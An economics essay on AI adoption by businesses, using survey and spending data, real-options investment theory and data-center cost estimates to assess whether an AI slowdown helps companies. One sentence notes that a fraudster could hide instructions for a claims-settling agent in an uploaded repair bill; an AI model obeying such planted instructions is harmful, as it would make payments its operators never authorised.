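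Businesses expect total AI use to reach 28.2% within six months, almost certainly counting firms that already use it. Lichtenberg calls this "another 28.2%" of businesses, which would bring the total above half. But he also reports that actual use is 2.3 points above what firms predicted six months ago, which implies a prediction of 22.7%. That falls within the 20% to 23% range the Census Bureau gave for total use expected in the spring. Businesses therefore expect a rise of about three points, from 25%, by the middle of 2027. They may be guessing slightly low again, but their answers give no sign of a sudden increase.

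A count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank with 50,000 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a special AI supplement to the Census survey for November 2025 to January 2026 and found that 18% of firms used AI, but that these firms accounted for 32% of employment. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50% to 60% used it. Rajan's complaint is about banks and other large companies, so the 25% headline figure probably understates the share of such companies that have at least started using AI.

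According to the supplement, 57% of firms that used AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and two-thirds used it only to help people with their tasks. The 43% with AI in four or more functions made up about 8% of all firms, and the third that used it for more than helping people made up about 6%. If the proportions among users have held while overall use rose to 25%, those shares of all firms are now about 11% and 9%.

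These are the closest official statistics to a count of advanced AI use, but they are only a rough guide. A company could give six departments a tool for drafting emails without handing any whole process over to AI, while another could have AI agents settle all its small insurance claims and still count as using AI in only one function. But only 2% of firms told the Bureau that AI had reduced their employment, which would be surprising if many had handed over whole processes.

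### Counting workers and profits

Surveys of employees give higher figures. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. The 53% includes people who use a chatbot only a few times a year. The 16% is closer to what Rajan means by daily work, although some daily users may use AI only for simple tasks such as correcting spelling.

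Surveys from late 2025 already showed a gap between workers and firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) compared several of them and found that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work, compared with about 18% of firms. The gap exists partly because of large employers and partly because some employees use AI at firms that have not adopted it. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, five percentage points more than the share of firms that used it in a business function. An employee who pastes a contract into a personal chatbot account may save an hour without the firm reorganizing any of its work.

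McKinsey (2026), the consulting firm, found in *The state of AI in 2026* that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Even a small saving in one department would count as an effect. Ma (2026), in *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case*, quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, as saying that AI has "delivered zero financial payoff" to American companies outside big tech. Slok looked for rising profit margins and revenue per worker across the S&P 500 index of large companies, and found them only among the seven largest technology firms.

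McKinsey's 37% and Slok's zero are compatible, because gains at a minority of companies can be too small to move an index. Slok's test is also hard to pass because new technologies tend to raise measured productivity only after a delay. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that output per worker is already climbing fast in a few American industries that use a lot of AI. So some firms get large results that don't show up in the average.

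### Following the money

Spending on AI is a better guide to how deeply companies use it than yes-or-no answers about whether they do, because a company that hands whole processes to AI runs up a large bill. The best public data come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for more than 70,000 American businesses. According to TechInformed, Ramp counts spending on chatbot and coding-agent subscriptions, rented AI chips, and tokens, the small pieces of text that labs use to measure and charge for use.

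Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for AI in October. That is more than twice the Census figure, mainly because Ramp's customers are, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, far more tech-forward than businesses in general. Ramp's figure also leaves out free chatbots and AI built into other software. That may explain why Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* said the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". At October's pace of one percentage point a month, the share paying for AI would take more than three years to reach 100%.

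In October the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI, less than the $20 a month that OpenAI has long charged an individual for a basic subscription. Firms in the top 10% spent $801, and those in the top 1% spent $10,200, as much as many salaries. SemiAnalysis estimates that the median Fortune 500 company spends well below $100 per employee a year, which puts the typical large corporation near the bottom of this range. A bank would struggle to run many of its processes with AI on that budget, even at current prices.

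Kharazian calculates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) repeated the figure in September as a share of the two labs' enterprise revenue, and 许 (2026) repeated it in Chinese in October, in *AI交易裂缝扩大* ("Cracks in the AI trade widen"). Both took it from Ramp, so they add no new evidence. Ramp can see only what its own customers pay, and 1% of those customers is about 700 companies. Its customers are a young and technical group of firms, so the labs' total revenue may be spread differently.

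Other data suggest that companies' use of advanced AI remains very uneven. 许 cites an estimate by the data firm YipitData that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers accounted for 46% of its revenue in August, up from 25% a year earlier. He also cites Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company disclosed that two unnamed customers provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue.

AI use may be less concentrated than AI spending, because some of the biggest customers resell what they buy. Cursor, a coding tool, has bought large amounts of Anthropic's Claude to serve its own customers, so one customer in Anthropic's accounts may represent thousands of programmers elsewhere. Even so, most of those programmers probably work at companies similar to the biggest spenders. Slok, also using Ramp's data, says that 80% of the top 1% of spenders are backed by venture capital, and Kharazian finds them mainly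 in technology, finance and technical services.

Advanced users appear to be few, as Rajan's second premise requires, but they buy most of the AI. A shortage would barely affect a typical manufacturer, but it would immediately hurt several hundred heavy users, including startups whose whole product depends on a model. The number of firms affected is therefore a poor measure of the harm a slowdown would do.

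### Which departments, and on which days?

Kharazian has also begun to sort spending by department. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could classify. Customer service and support accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. All other departments, including accounting, purchasing, legal and personnel, made up less than 15%. Rajan's contract and invoice bots would fall in this last group.

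The jump in customer service is the strongest evidence here against the view that companies will take years to adopt advanced AI. Kharazian thinks firms may be deploying chatbots. But a department's share can multiply quickly when it starts near zero, and Rajan's bank also has a chatbot.

Spending also understates the growth in use, because prices have fallen fast. According to Fortune, the effective price that businesses on Ramp paid for a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. Kharazian reports that it fell a further 21% over the following month, while spending on tokens grew 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. After a 21% price drop, the same spending buys over a quarter more tokens.

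Some companies that use AI have decided they don't need the best models. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, Kharazian reports hearing from businesses that made cheaper models the default for all employees because they performed well enough. The most capable models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%. This supports Rajan's suspicion that the labs are improving their models faster than ordinary customers are finding uses for them.

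*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens and Kharazian, 2026) is the most direct attempt to detect agents working alone. If agents worked around the clock without supervision, their token use should be spread more evenly over the week than office work is. Perfectly even use would put one-seventh (14.3%) on Sunday. Sunday's share was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and had fallen to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. The paper concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

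That conclusion is reasonable, but it concerns autonomy, which is a stricter test than advanced use. An accountant who gives an agent a month of invoices on Tuesday morning and reviews the exceptions an hour later has handed over a whole task during office hours. An agent that answers other businesses' questions will also do little on Sunday, when few questions arrive. The falling share may even be a sign of wider adoption. If the early users were programmers who also worked at weekends, Sunday's share would drop as ordinary office staff joined them. Sunday use still grew if total use rose by more than 56% over the period, and 许 cites a Goldman Sachs estimate, from other data, that demand for tokens had grown about eighteenfold since December.

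Ramp also uses cached tokens as a proxy for agent use. An agent rereads the same instructions and files at every step of a job, so the provider stores that text and charges less to process it again. A person asking single questions produces few cached tokens. Ramp has used this measure to show that businesses use Google's models for agents much less than its competitors' models. But a long chatbot conversation can also produce cached tokens, and the comparison between suppliers doesn't measure how many companies run agents.

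### The companies that have gone furthest

Advanced use of AI is already routine at the leading AI labs. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that month, according to an October 2026 securities filing by Anthropic. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Lines of code overstate the gain, since 45 times as much code is not 45 times as useful, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the figures because it sells Claude. But its engineers' job has changed, and they now spend much of their time directing and reviewing the model's work.

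Individual projects are more persuasive, because the finished program either runs or does not. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising. GitHub rebuilt the program behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer did most of this with a team in support, spent about $120,000 on AI, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

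These cases rule out one reading of Rajan's column, that the models companies can buy are too weak for serious work. They do not show that many companies use the models for such work. Anthropic, Bun and GitHub all make software, and their engineers were the people most likely to use AI this way first.

### Why the others are slower

Agents are well suited to rewriting programs, as they are to solving mathematical problems, because they have all the material they need and a computer can check the result. The engineer runs the old and new versions on the same input, and if the outputs differ, the agent tries again before any customer sees the mistake.

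An insurance company that wants an agent to settle claims for water damage has none of these advantages. Its policies may be in one system, its photographs in another, and the records of a firm it bought in 2009 in a third that only two employees understand. Somebody has to connect these systems before the agent can settle claims. Letting the agent make payments also creates a security risk, since a fraudster could hide instructions for it in an uploaded repair bill.

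Errors also accumulate over a long task. Suppose that settling a claim takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete only about 67% of claims without a mistake. The insurer can have an employee check every file, but if a claim takes 30 minutes to settle by hand and 20 to check, the agent saves only ten minutes. Checking is slow because deciding whether a settlement is reasonable takes judgment. There is no old program to compare it with, and the insurer may not learn that a refusal was wrong until the customer sues a year later.

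At that point someone has to answer for the decision. Slok argues that business intelligence is mostly judgment, which depends on context, and that AI does not understand accountability, trust or a company's unwritten rules. He overstates this, since a model can learn an unwritten rule once someone writes it down. But he is right that an insurer cannot discipline a model or send it to explain itself to a regulator. A manager who must take the blame when an agent refuses something has good reason to keep a person in charge of those decisions.

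Even an agent that works perfectly may change little unless the company reorganizes the work around it. If an insurance claim takes 12 days because it waits on four desks, an agent that does one desk's work in a minute removes only that desk's wait. To get the rest of the gain, the insurer has to combine jobs, change who may approve what, and retrain or dismiss people who know how the old process works. Large companies find this difficult with any technology.

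Mohamed El-Erian, an economist and president of Queens' College, Cambridge, cites a Google study that found AI has spread very widely but is not yet used deeply in workflows, leaving much of its potential to raise productivity untapped. The finding is somewhat more credible because Google sells AI and would presumably have preferred to report deeper use. It also fits the independent figures, which show that half of employees try AI and the median firm spends $16 per employee on it.

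Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) generalize this pattern in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended tasks. Rewriting the programs is a task with checkable results, while most of the insurer's disputed claims are open-ended.

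Token prices support their view. If a lack of compute were the main obstacle for ordinary companies, they would probably bid up the price of tokens. Instead, the price has been falling while most of them buy very little. The best objection is that a better model can do some of the organizational work. An agent that can read three incompatible databases spares the insurer from merging them, and one that makes a mistake on one step in a thousand completes 98% of those 20-step claims correctly instead of 67%. Improvements like these could shorten the work considerably, but the insurer would still have to decide who is responsible for the 2% of claims handled incorrectly.

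## What can companies gain from more time?

An insurer that postpones deploying its claims agent for a year gives up a year of savings, so the delay has to bring some benefit in return. Economists identified that benefit in the 1980s and 1990s. Their theory is standard economics rather than Rajan's own, but it is the natural support for a claim like his, and it also shows when such a claim fails.

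### The value of waiting

Business schools teach companies to invest if the income they expect from a project, in today's money, is at least as large as its cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains why this rule goes wrong when a company can postpone an investment but cannot undo it. By investing now, the company gives up the chance to decide later with better information, and the rule leaves the value of that chance out of the project's cost.

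Suppose that an AI system costs an insurer $10 million, including the work of connecting its databases and retraining its staff, and that the insurer can't resell it. The system will be worth either $16 million or $6 million, with equal odds, and in a year the insurer will know which. If it invests now, it pays $10 million for something worth $11 million on average, a gain of $1 million. If it waits, it invests only in the good case and gains $6 million half the time. At an interest rate of 10%, that is worth 0.5 × 6 / 1.1, or about $2.7 million today.

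Waiting is therefore $1.7 million better. The insurer avoids a 50% chance of losing $4 million, which saves it $2 million on average, but gives up about $0.3 million because the good outcome arrives a year later.

This result depends on the insurer being unable to get its money back. If it could get a full refund in the bad case, investing now would gain $3 million on average, and waiting would be a mistake. A lot of AI spending is close to refundable, since a firm that pays by the token can stop next month. Business Today's *India Inc has 5–10 years of AI implementation runway* (2026) describes a general shift in AI from capital spending to running costs. But a firm can't get a refund on a reorganization, and Pindyck counts the costs of hiring, training and firing among the reasons investments are hard to reverse. So an insurer has little to gain by delaying a subscription to an AI service,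 but it might gain a great deal by waiting to rebuild its claims department around that service.

The insurer also has to learn something while it waits. If it knows no more after a year, it takes the same $1 million gamble and has lost about $90,000 by waiting. It can learn some things by watching, such as what tokens will cost, which suppliers survive and how regulators treat the first disputed refusals. But it needs a trial on real files to find out whether a model can read the records of the firm it bought in 2009. If a trial were the only way to find out what the system is worth, the insurer could spend up to $1.7 million on one and still do better than by investing at once.

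In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) solved a more realistic version of the problem, in which a project's value changes continuously and the company can invest at any time. They found that the best policy is to wait until the value reaches some multiple of the cost, and that this multiple can be two under reasonable assumptions. At that multiple, a company would not yet buy a $10 million system worth $19 million.

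In an earlier version, McDonald and Siegel (1982) derive the multiple as b / (b − 1), where b is the positive solution of r = ½σ²b(b − 1) + αb. Here r is the interest rate, σ² measures how much the project's value fluctuates from year to year, and α is the growth in value the company expects. If r and σ² are both 0.02 and α is zero, b is 2, and so is the multiple. The business-school rule then assigns no value to a project worth exactly what it costs, but by this formula the right to invest in it later is worth 25 cents per dollar of its cost. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) sets out the theory at book length and applies it to hiring and new products as well as equipment.

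Competition can eliminate the gain from waiting. If rivals build first and win some of the insurer's customers, its good outcome will be worth less than $16 million by the time it invests. Waiting and investing now are equally valuable when that outcome is worth about $12.2 million, because 0.5 × (12.2 − 10) / 1.1 equals the $1 million from investing now. Below that, the insurer should invest immediately despite the risk. McDonald and Siegel represent the gradual arrival of competitors with a negative α. If the project's value shrinks by 5% a year, the multiple falls from 2 to about 1.2, and the right to invest later is worth only 6.3 cents on the dollar.

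### Companies could always have waited

The main objection to Rajan's third premise is that companies could already wait without a slowdown. Three-quarters of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they don't use AI. Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the Indian software company Zoho, said in June that Zoho would invest in AI at a measured pace and not chase the spending spree, according to Rediff's *Sridhar Vembu On Why Zoho Won't Chase AI Investment Bubble* (2026). If waiting is worth $2.7 million to the insurer, it should wait regardless of how many data centers others are building. The slowdown helps only if it changes one of the numbers in the example.

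A slowdown most plausibly helps the insurer by reducing its rivals' head start. Suppose that during the boom a year's head start would have cut the insurer's good outcome to $12 million. Waiting would then be worth $0.9 million, so the insurer invests now and accepts an even chance of a failed system. If slower building holds the rivals back enough to keep the good outcome at $14 million, waiting is worth $1.8 million. The insurer can then wait instead of taking that risk, and it is $0.8 million better off than during the boom.

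The logic is sound, but most rivals spend too little on AI for a shortage of data centers to hold them back. A shortage would mainly slow the heavy users, including the young companies that Rajan expected to push older ones into adopting AI. Reducing that pressure would help an established insurer but might delay cheaper policies for its customers. Part of the insurer's $0.8 million gain is money its competitors would lose.

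Holding every company back at once can also reduce what each one learns by waiting, because companies learn a lot from the mistakes of whoever goes first. If no insurer tries a claims agent this year, all of them will know about as little next year as they do now, and the wait will have been worth $0.9 million instead of $1.8 million. For the wait to be worth the larger amount, the slowdown would have to delay rivals' full rollouts without stopping their experiments. That is possible, because experiments use much less compute, but an anxious board may cut both.

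Companies that have finished their trials only lose from a slowdown. An insurer that already knows its system will be worth $16 million, for example, has nothing left to learn, and a year's delay costs it more than $0.5 million. If that $16 million is what remains after a lifetime token bill of $4 million, and scarce compute raises token prices by half, the bill rises by $2 million and the insurer's profit falls from $6 million to $4 million. Few companies are in this position, but they buy most of the AI, so the total loss could be large.

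Scarcity would also hurt some of the companies still waiting, because falling prices are a good reason to wait. If the insurer expected its system to cost $8 million next year instead of $10 million, waiting would be worth $3.6 million. If it expected a cost above $13.8 million, it should buy now. Token prices were still dropping quickly in the autumn of 2026, so buyers had this reason to wait before any slowdown reached them. A shortage would weaken it. The effect is probably modest for a typical company, since most of its costs are for its own staff's work, not tokens.

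A slowdown could also help if it made the future easier to predict. Pindyck concludes that a government that wants more investment may achieve more through stability and credibility than through tax incentives or lower interest rates. If new models arrived less often, a manager could choose one and expect the choice to last. But the slowdown of 2026 has so far come with a share price crash, a wave of local moratoriums and doubts about whether CoreWeave can pay its debts. By the theory, a company choosing a supplier should now wait longer than it would have in the spring, but only because investing has become riskier.

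### Paying first and gaining later

Companies can also use extra time to prepare, which costs money before it earns any. In 2021 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the resulting pattern a productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and then climbs past its starting point. Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026) applies the idea to AI. Firms divert substantial resources to reorganization, data infrastructure and integration, so their production costs can rise for a while even as the technology improves.

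A hypothetical claims department has 100 people who settle 1,000 claims a week. For a year, ten of them sort old records and train their colleagues while the other 90 settle 900 claims a week, so measured output per worker falls by 10%. The next year, with the records in order and an AI agent doing the routine work, the same 100 people settle 1,300 claims a week. The ten were building something valuable, but the accounts record their wages as a cost and don't record a well-organized department as an asset. Statistics therefore make the first year look worse than it was and the second year look better, because some of the second year's output comes from an unrecorded investment.

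Whether a pause helps depends on what those ten people do during it. If the insurer keeps them preparing, it reaches 1,300 claims a week on schedule, provided that existing models are good enough. If it sends them back to their desks until the future of AI is clearer, it settles 1,000 claims a week during the pause, but the preparation, the dip and the gains all come a year late. Over the two years, the insurer averages 1,100 claims a week if it keeps preparing and 950 if it stops.

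Some preparation keeps its value whichever model a company buys. Clean records are useful with any model, and so is a clear rule about who answers for a wrongly refused claim. Zoho seems to be taking this approach, since Vembu named data curation among the things it would keep paying for. Other preparation is tied to a particular product. If training staff on one lab's tool costs the insurer $2 million and each new release makes that training obsolete, the insurer pays $2 million a year when releases come annually and $1 million a year when they come every two years. Slower progress would save companies money on this second kind of preparation, which is a narrower benefit than having more time to prepare in general. A sensible company would do the first kind of work now and put off the second, and it could have done so without a slowdown.

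A one-year pause may also be short compared with the work companies have to do. Srikanth Velamakanni, who heads the Indian technology industry association Nasscom, told Business Today that Indian companies would have five to ten years of AI implementation ahead of them even if innovation stopped immediately. He also runs Fractal, a company that sells such work, so he has a reason to give a high number. But even if his estimate is twice the true figure, a one-year pause would cover less than half of that work.

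By contrast, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a speech published in February (Federal Reserve, 2026) that AI adoption may be much faster than that of earlier general-purpose technologies, leaving businesses and workers less time to adapt. If Barr is right, an extra year matters more, especially to workers, who can't choose when their employer reorganizes. It would also give employers a better chance to find the uses Rajan hopes for, in which AI helps people do their jobs. If Velamakanni is right, companies already have all the technology they can absorb for years, and a delay to the next model would neither help nor hurt them much.

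So far the statistics don't show where companies are on the curve. In the Liberty Street post, the economist Simone Lenzu drew the J with a red triangle on it and the question "Are we here?" Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI has had only small effects on American productivity, and they attribute most of the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate generative AI. The many firms that use AI lightly or not at all can hardly be at the bottom of the J, because they haven't begun the reorganization that causes the dip.

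Past technological revolutions give companies some reason to be patient. Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) notes that productivity gains from such revolutions run into frictions and take time. But in its first year, a project that will never pay off looks much like one that will pay off late, so anyone defending a bad investment can point to the J-curve. In February, Ma's *AI is everywhere except in the data* (2026) reported that Torsten Slok, the economist who could find no payoff outside big tech, had already allowed that AI might have a J-curve before adding "Maybe not".

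### Better products, and a longer boom

Buyers would benefit more from the extra time if AI developers spent it making their products easier to use. MacCarthy and Klaus hope this will happen, and they think existing models are capable enough for almost all normal business uses. They point out that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model at the time, had leveled off at about 11% of the revenue from the company's tools. They expect companies to take decades to fit AI into their processes. Slower data center construction should push the labs toward helping with that work by making new models more expensive to train.

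MacCarthy and Klaus describe the labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose that a better model would let one lab take $30 billion of business from the other, and that training it costs $20 billion. Each lab will train the model whatever the other does, because the cost is less than the $30 billion it could gain or lose. Both train, neither wins any customers, and each is $20 billion poorer. If scarce compute raises the cost to $35 billion, neither has a reason to train, and both can use their compute to serve customers, which earns revenue. The argument works only if the gain from winning is small enough, since a lab that expects $300 billion will readily pay the extra $15 billion.

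Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, observes that AI labs have to pay for one research cycle after another while also securing enough infrastructure to serve fast-growing demand. A coordinated slowdown could ease this financial pressure, although Hsiao found no public evidence that this was why people had been calling for one.

MacCarthy and Klaus's case is weakest in its idea that customers who don't buy the best model don't benefit from it. The cheap model that a bank finds good enough today may well be as capable as the best model of a year or two ago, and it exists because labs kept training. If they stopped, the bank would have better software around its model but would wait longer for a model that makes fewer mistakes. That could leave an insurer worse off if its agent still gets a third of its claims wrong.

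MacCarthy and Klaus also doubt whether serving customers will be profitable. Besides choosing cheaper models, companies are adopting software that sends each task to the least expensive model able to do it. Goldman Sachs has banned non-engineering employees from using advanced AI tools because of concerns about risk, expense and productivity. The Bank of England estimates that AI has added only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth since early 2024. Customers this cautious may not provide the revenue the labs would need if they gave up hope of winning the race. But more useful products might persuade exactly these customers.

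Some investors see a different benefit. In *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, Ma (2026) quotes Ed Yardeni, a veteran market analyst, who described the financial, physical and political limits on building as "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". When capital is harder to get, lenders choose projects more carefully, and the industry is less likely to build far too much and then collapse. Yardeni expected the hyperscalers to keep their access to capital and continue spending. Ma cites projections that the five largest will invest $1 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030, which would keep spending level over that period.

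Yardeni wrote this in the last week of October, days before chip stocks lost an eighth of their value in one session. The crash shows how much his argument depends on the limits being mild, though it doesn't refute him, because he had warned that shares could fall further if any of the limits tightened. More careful lenders will turn down the worst projects, but if they become frightened, they may turn down good ones too.

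Companies outside the AI industry could gain from cheaper credit. Krugman (2026) argues in *AI Versus Everything Else* that spending on data centers is crowding out other investment. When the economy is near full employment, heavy borrowing by one industry pushes up interest rates for everyone, and other firms invest less. A slowdown should partly reverse this, which would help, for example, a manufacturer that wants a loan for a new production line.

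Companies that do want AI have different interests from those building data centers. MacCarthy and Klaus quote the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who thinks the backlash against data centers might save the AI companies "from themselves". They imagine an industry that can support 100 new data centers and plans to build 1,000. The extra 900 would be a disaster for their owners and lenders, but customers could rent compute in them very cheaply, at least until the owners went bankrupt. Preventing the glut therefore protects the builders partly at the customers' expense. But an insurer that has spent two years rebuilding its claims department around one lab's model may prefer the higher price if it means the lab will be in business when the work is finished.

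## Was too much being spent on data centers?

Preventing a glut is worthwhile only if one was coming. If the AI industry was going to build far more data center capacity than its customers would pay for, a slowdown spares the data centers' owners and lenders some losses. If customers would have filled the new data centers, a slowdown costs the owners profits and leaves customers short of compute.

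### The $10 trillion scenario

Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate and finance at Columbia Business School, bases his total for the American build-out mainly on the cost of a 200-megawatt campus. He puts that cost at $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. Five such campuses make a gigawatt, which gives his figure of $41 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the 183 gigawatts he expects developers to complete by 2032 would cost about $7.5 trillion. He estimates total spending from 2025 through 2032 at $10.3 trillion, and spending on projects that open after 2032 presumably accounts for most of the difference.

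That comes to 3.63% of American GDP a year. In a March draft of the paper, Van Nieuwerburgh gave comparable averages for earlier booms: 2.4% for the railroads between 1865 and 1890, 1.6% for the interstate highways, 1.1% for electrification, and 0.8% for the telecom networks of 1996 to 2003.

In a piece published by the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, Greenstein objects that people have mistaken this scenario for a forecast. It works out what would follow from a set of assumptions, without estimating how likely that outcome is once prices, bottlenecks and politics have had their effect. Van Nieuwerburgh assumed a huge build-out because he wanted to study how the industry could pay for one. Greenstein also points out that a newer version has slightly more capacity, 188 gigawatts, but costs nearly $9 trillion, or 3.2% of GDP. He finds it plausible that companies will build only half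 of that, though half would still match the interstate highways.

Current spending supports Greenstein. American spending on data centers, their equipment and factories for computer hardware had reached about 0.8% of GDP, according to an estimate in *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. Starting from that level, spending would have to rise well above 3.63% in later years to average 3.63% over eight years.

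Developers have spent very little on gigawatts that exist only in a scenario, so the total is a poor guide to whether the industry is spending too much. The answer depends on whether the capacity that companies actually build can earn back its cost.

### What one gigawatt has to earn

Suppose a company borrows the full $41 billion for a one-gigawatt campus at 7% interest. Two-thirds of the money buys equipment that lasts five years, and one-third buys buildings and power supply that last twenty. The table shows the cost of owning the campus in its first full year, in billions of dollars, both in this case and if the equipment becomes uncompetitive after three years.

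| | Equipment lasts five years | Equipment lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| Wear on equipment ($27.33 billion) | 5.47 | 9.11 |
| Wear on buildings and power supply ($13.67 billion) | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Interest at 7% on $41 billion | 2.87 | 2.87 |
| Total | 9.02 | 12.66 |

So the owner needs about $9 billion a year, or $12.7 billion if the equipment is short-lived, before paying for electricity and staff. The interest falls as the owner repays the loan. With equal yearly payments, as on a mortgage, the two totals would be about $8 billion and $11.7 billion.

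Customers rent chips by the hour. Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus holds about 1,170 racks of 72 Nvidia chips, so a gigawatt holds roughly 421,000 chips. To bring in $9 billion a year, the owner has to charge $2.44 an hour for every chip, day and night. If a third of the chips stand idle, the owner has to charge $3.66 an hour for each of the others. But in a glut, rivals with idle chips cut their prices, which pushes the owner to charge less.

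Delay is expensive too. If the campus is finished but has to wait a year for its grid connection, the owner pays about $2.9 billion in interest and earns nothing. The chips also lose $5.5 billion in value as they age. An owner who expects the delay can order the chips later and pay interest only on the buildings and power supply, a little under $1 billion. A slowdown that developers can plan for therefore costs them much less than one that comes after the chips are installed.

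### What the AI labs earn

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second and almost three times as much as a year earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the jump to new models, aggressive price cuts and more work on agents. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, puts the company's adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. Its costs therefore rose by about $4.1 billion while its revenue rose by $3.3 billion. But its loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09.

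Anthropic is closer to breaking even. It had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the same quarter, and made a profit of 15% on its adjusted measure, which leaves out some costs. Its revenue grew 47% that quarter and 144% the quarter before. Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI is probably smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales of this kind.

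Together the two labs took in about $27 billion, or $108 billion at an annual rate. The five hyperscalers' projected capital expenditure for 2026 is more than $800 billion. If all of it went into campuses like the one in the table, it would buy 19.5 gigawatts of capacity, and those campuses would have to earn about $176 billion a year. The labs could not pay that today even if they spent all their revenue on it.

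The labs are not the only customers. Google and Meta use their data centers for search and advertising, other companies rent computers for work unrelated to language models, and some of Amazon's spending goes to warehouses. But much of the new capacity is meant for the labs, and their growth matters more than their current size. If their combined revenue keeps growing 48% a quarter, it will pass $300 billion a year within three quarters. If the growth rate halves every quarter, their revenue will level off just below $170 billion a year.

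The latest figures support the faster path, at least for one month. Anthropic's run rate, a recent month's charges scaled up to a full year, rose by $10 billion in October to $81 billion, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). That is 14% growth in a month, or 48% over a quarter if it continued. Yet businesses on Ramp spent only 0.5% more on Anthropic's tokens in October. Perhaps most of the growth came from subscriptions, foreign customers or a few very large buyers outside Ramp's data.

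A run rate can mislead because it assumes that a good month will repeat for a whole year. In October, OpenAI gave a figure of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Anthropic warns that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

Anthropic nevertheless has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and the infrastructure behind it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic can cover that from its share sale alone, which raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company expects to incur $451.6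 billion of the total by the end of 2030. That leaves an average of about $117 billion a year after the first year, in addition to salaries and other expenses.

One more quarter like the last would bring Anthropic's run rate to about $119 billion, so these commitments are less reckless than their size suggests. But some of the contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the computers. This protects the data center's owner as long as Anthropic can pay.

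### Gartner's $4.9 trillion gap

In October, Gartner estimated that AI providers across the industry would spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 through 2030. Gartner (2026) calculates that data center owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to cover this spending and its financing costs and earn a 12% return. Hong (2026) reports that Gartner expects them to receive at most $3.6 trillion, with much of what customers spend on AI going to sellers of software and services instead. That would leave owners at least $4.9 trillion short. Gartner thinks they may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure, which means recording in their accounts that it is worth less than they paid.

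The weak point of Gartner's $8.5 trillion figure is its cut-off date. The figure is more than the entire sum invested, so Gartner apparently expects even a data center that opens in December 2030 to recoup its cost by the end of that month. Hardly any investment would meet that test.

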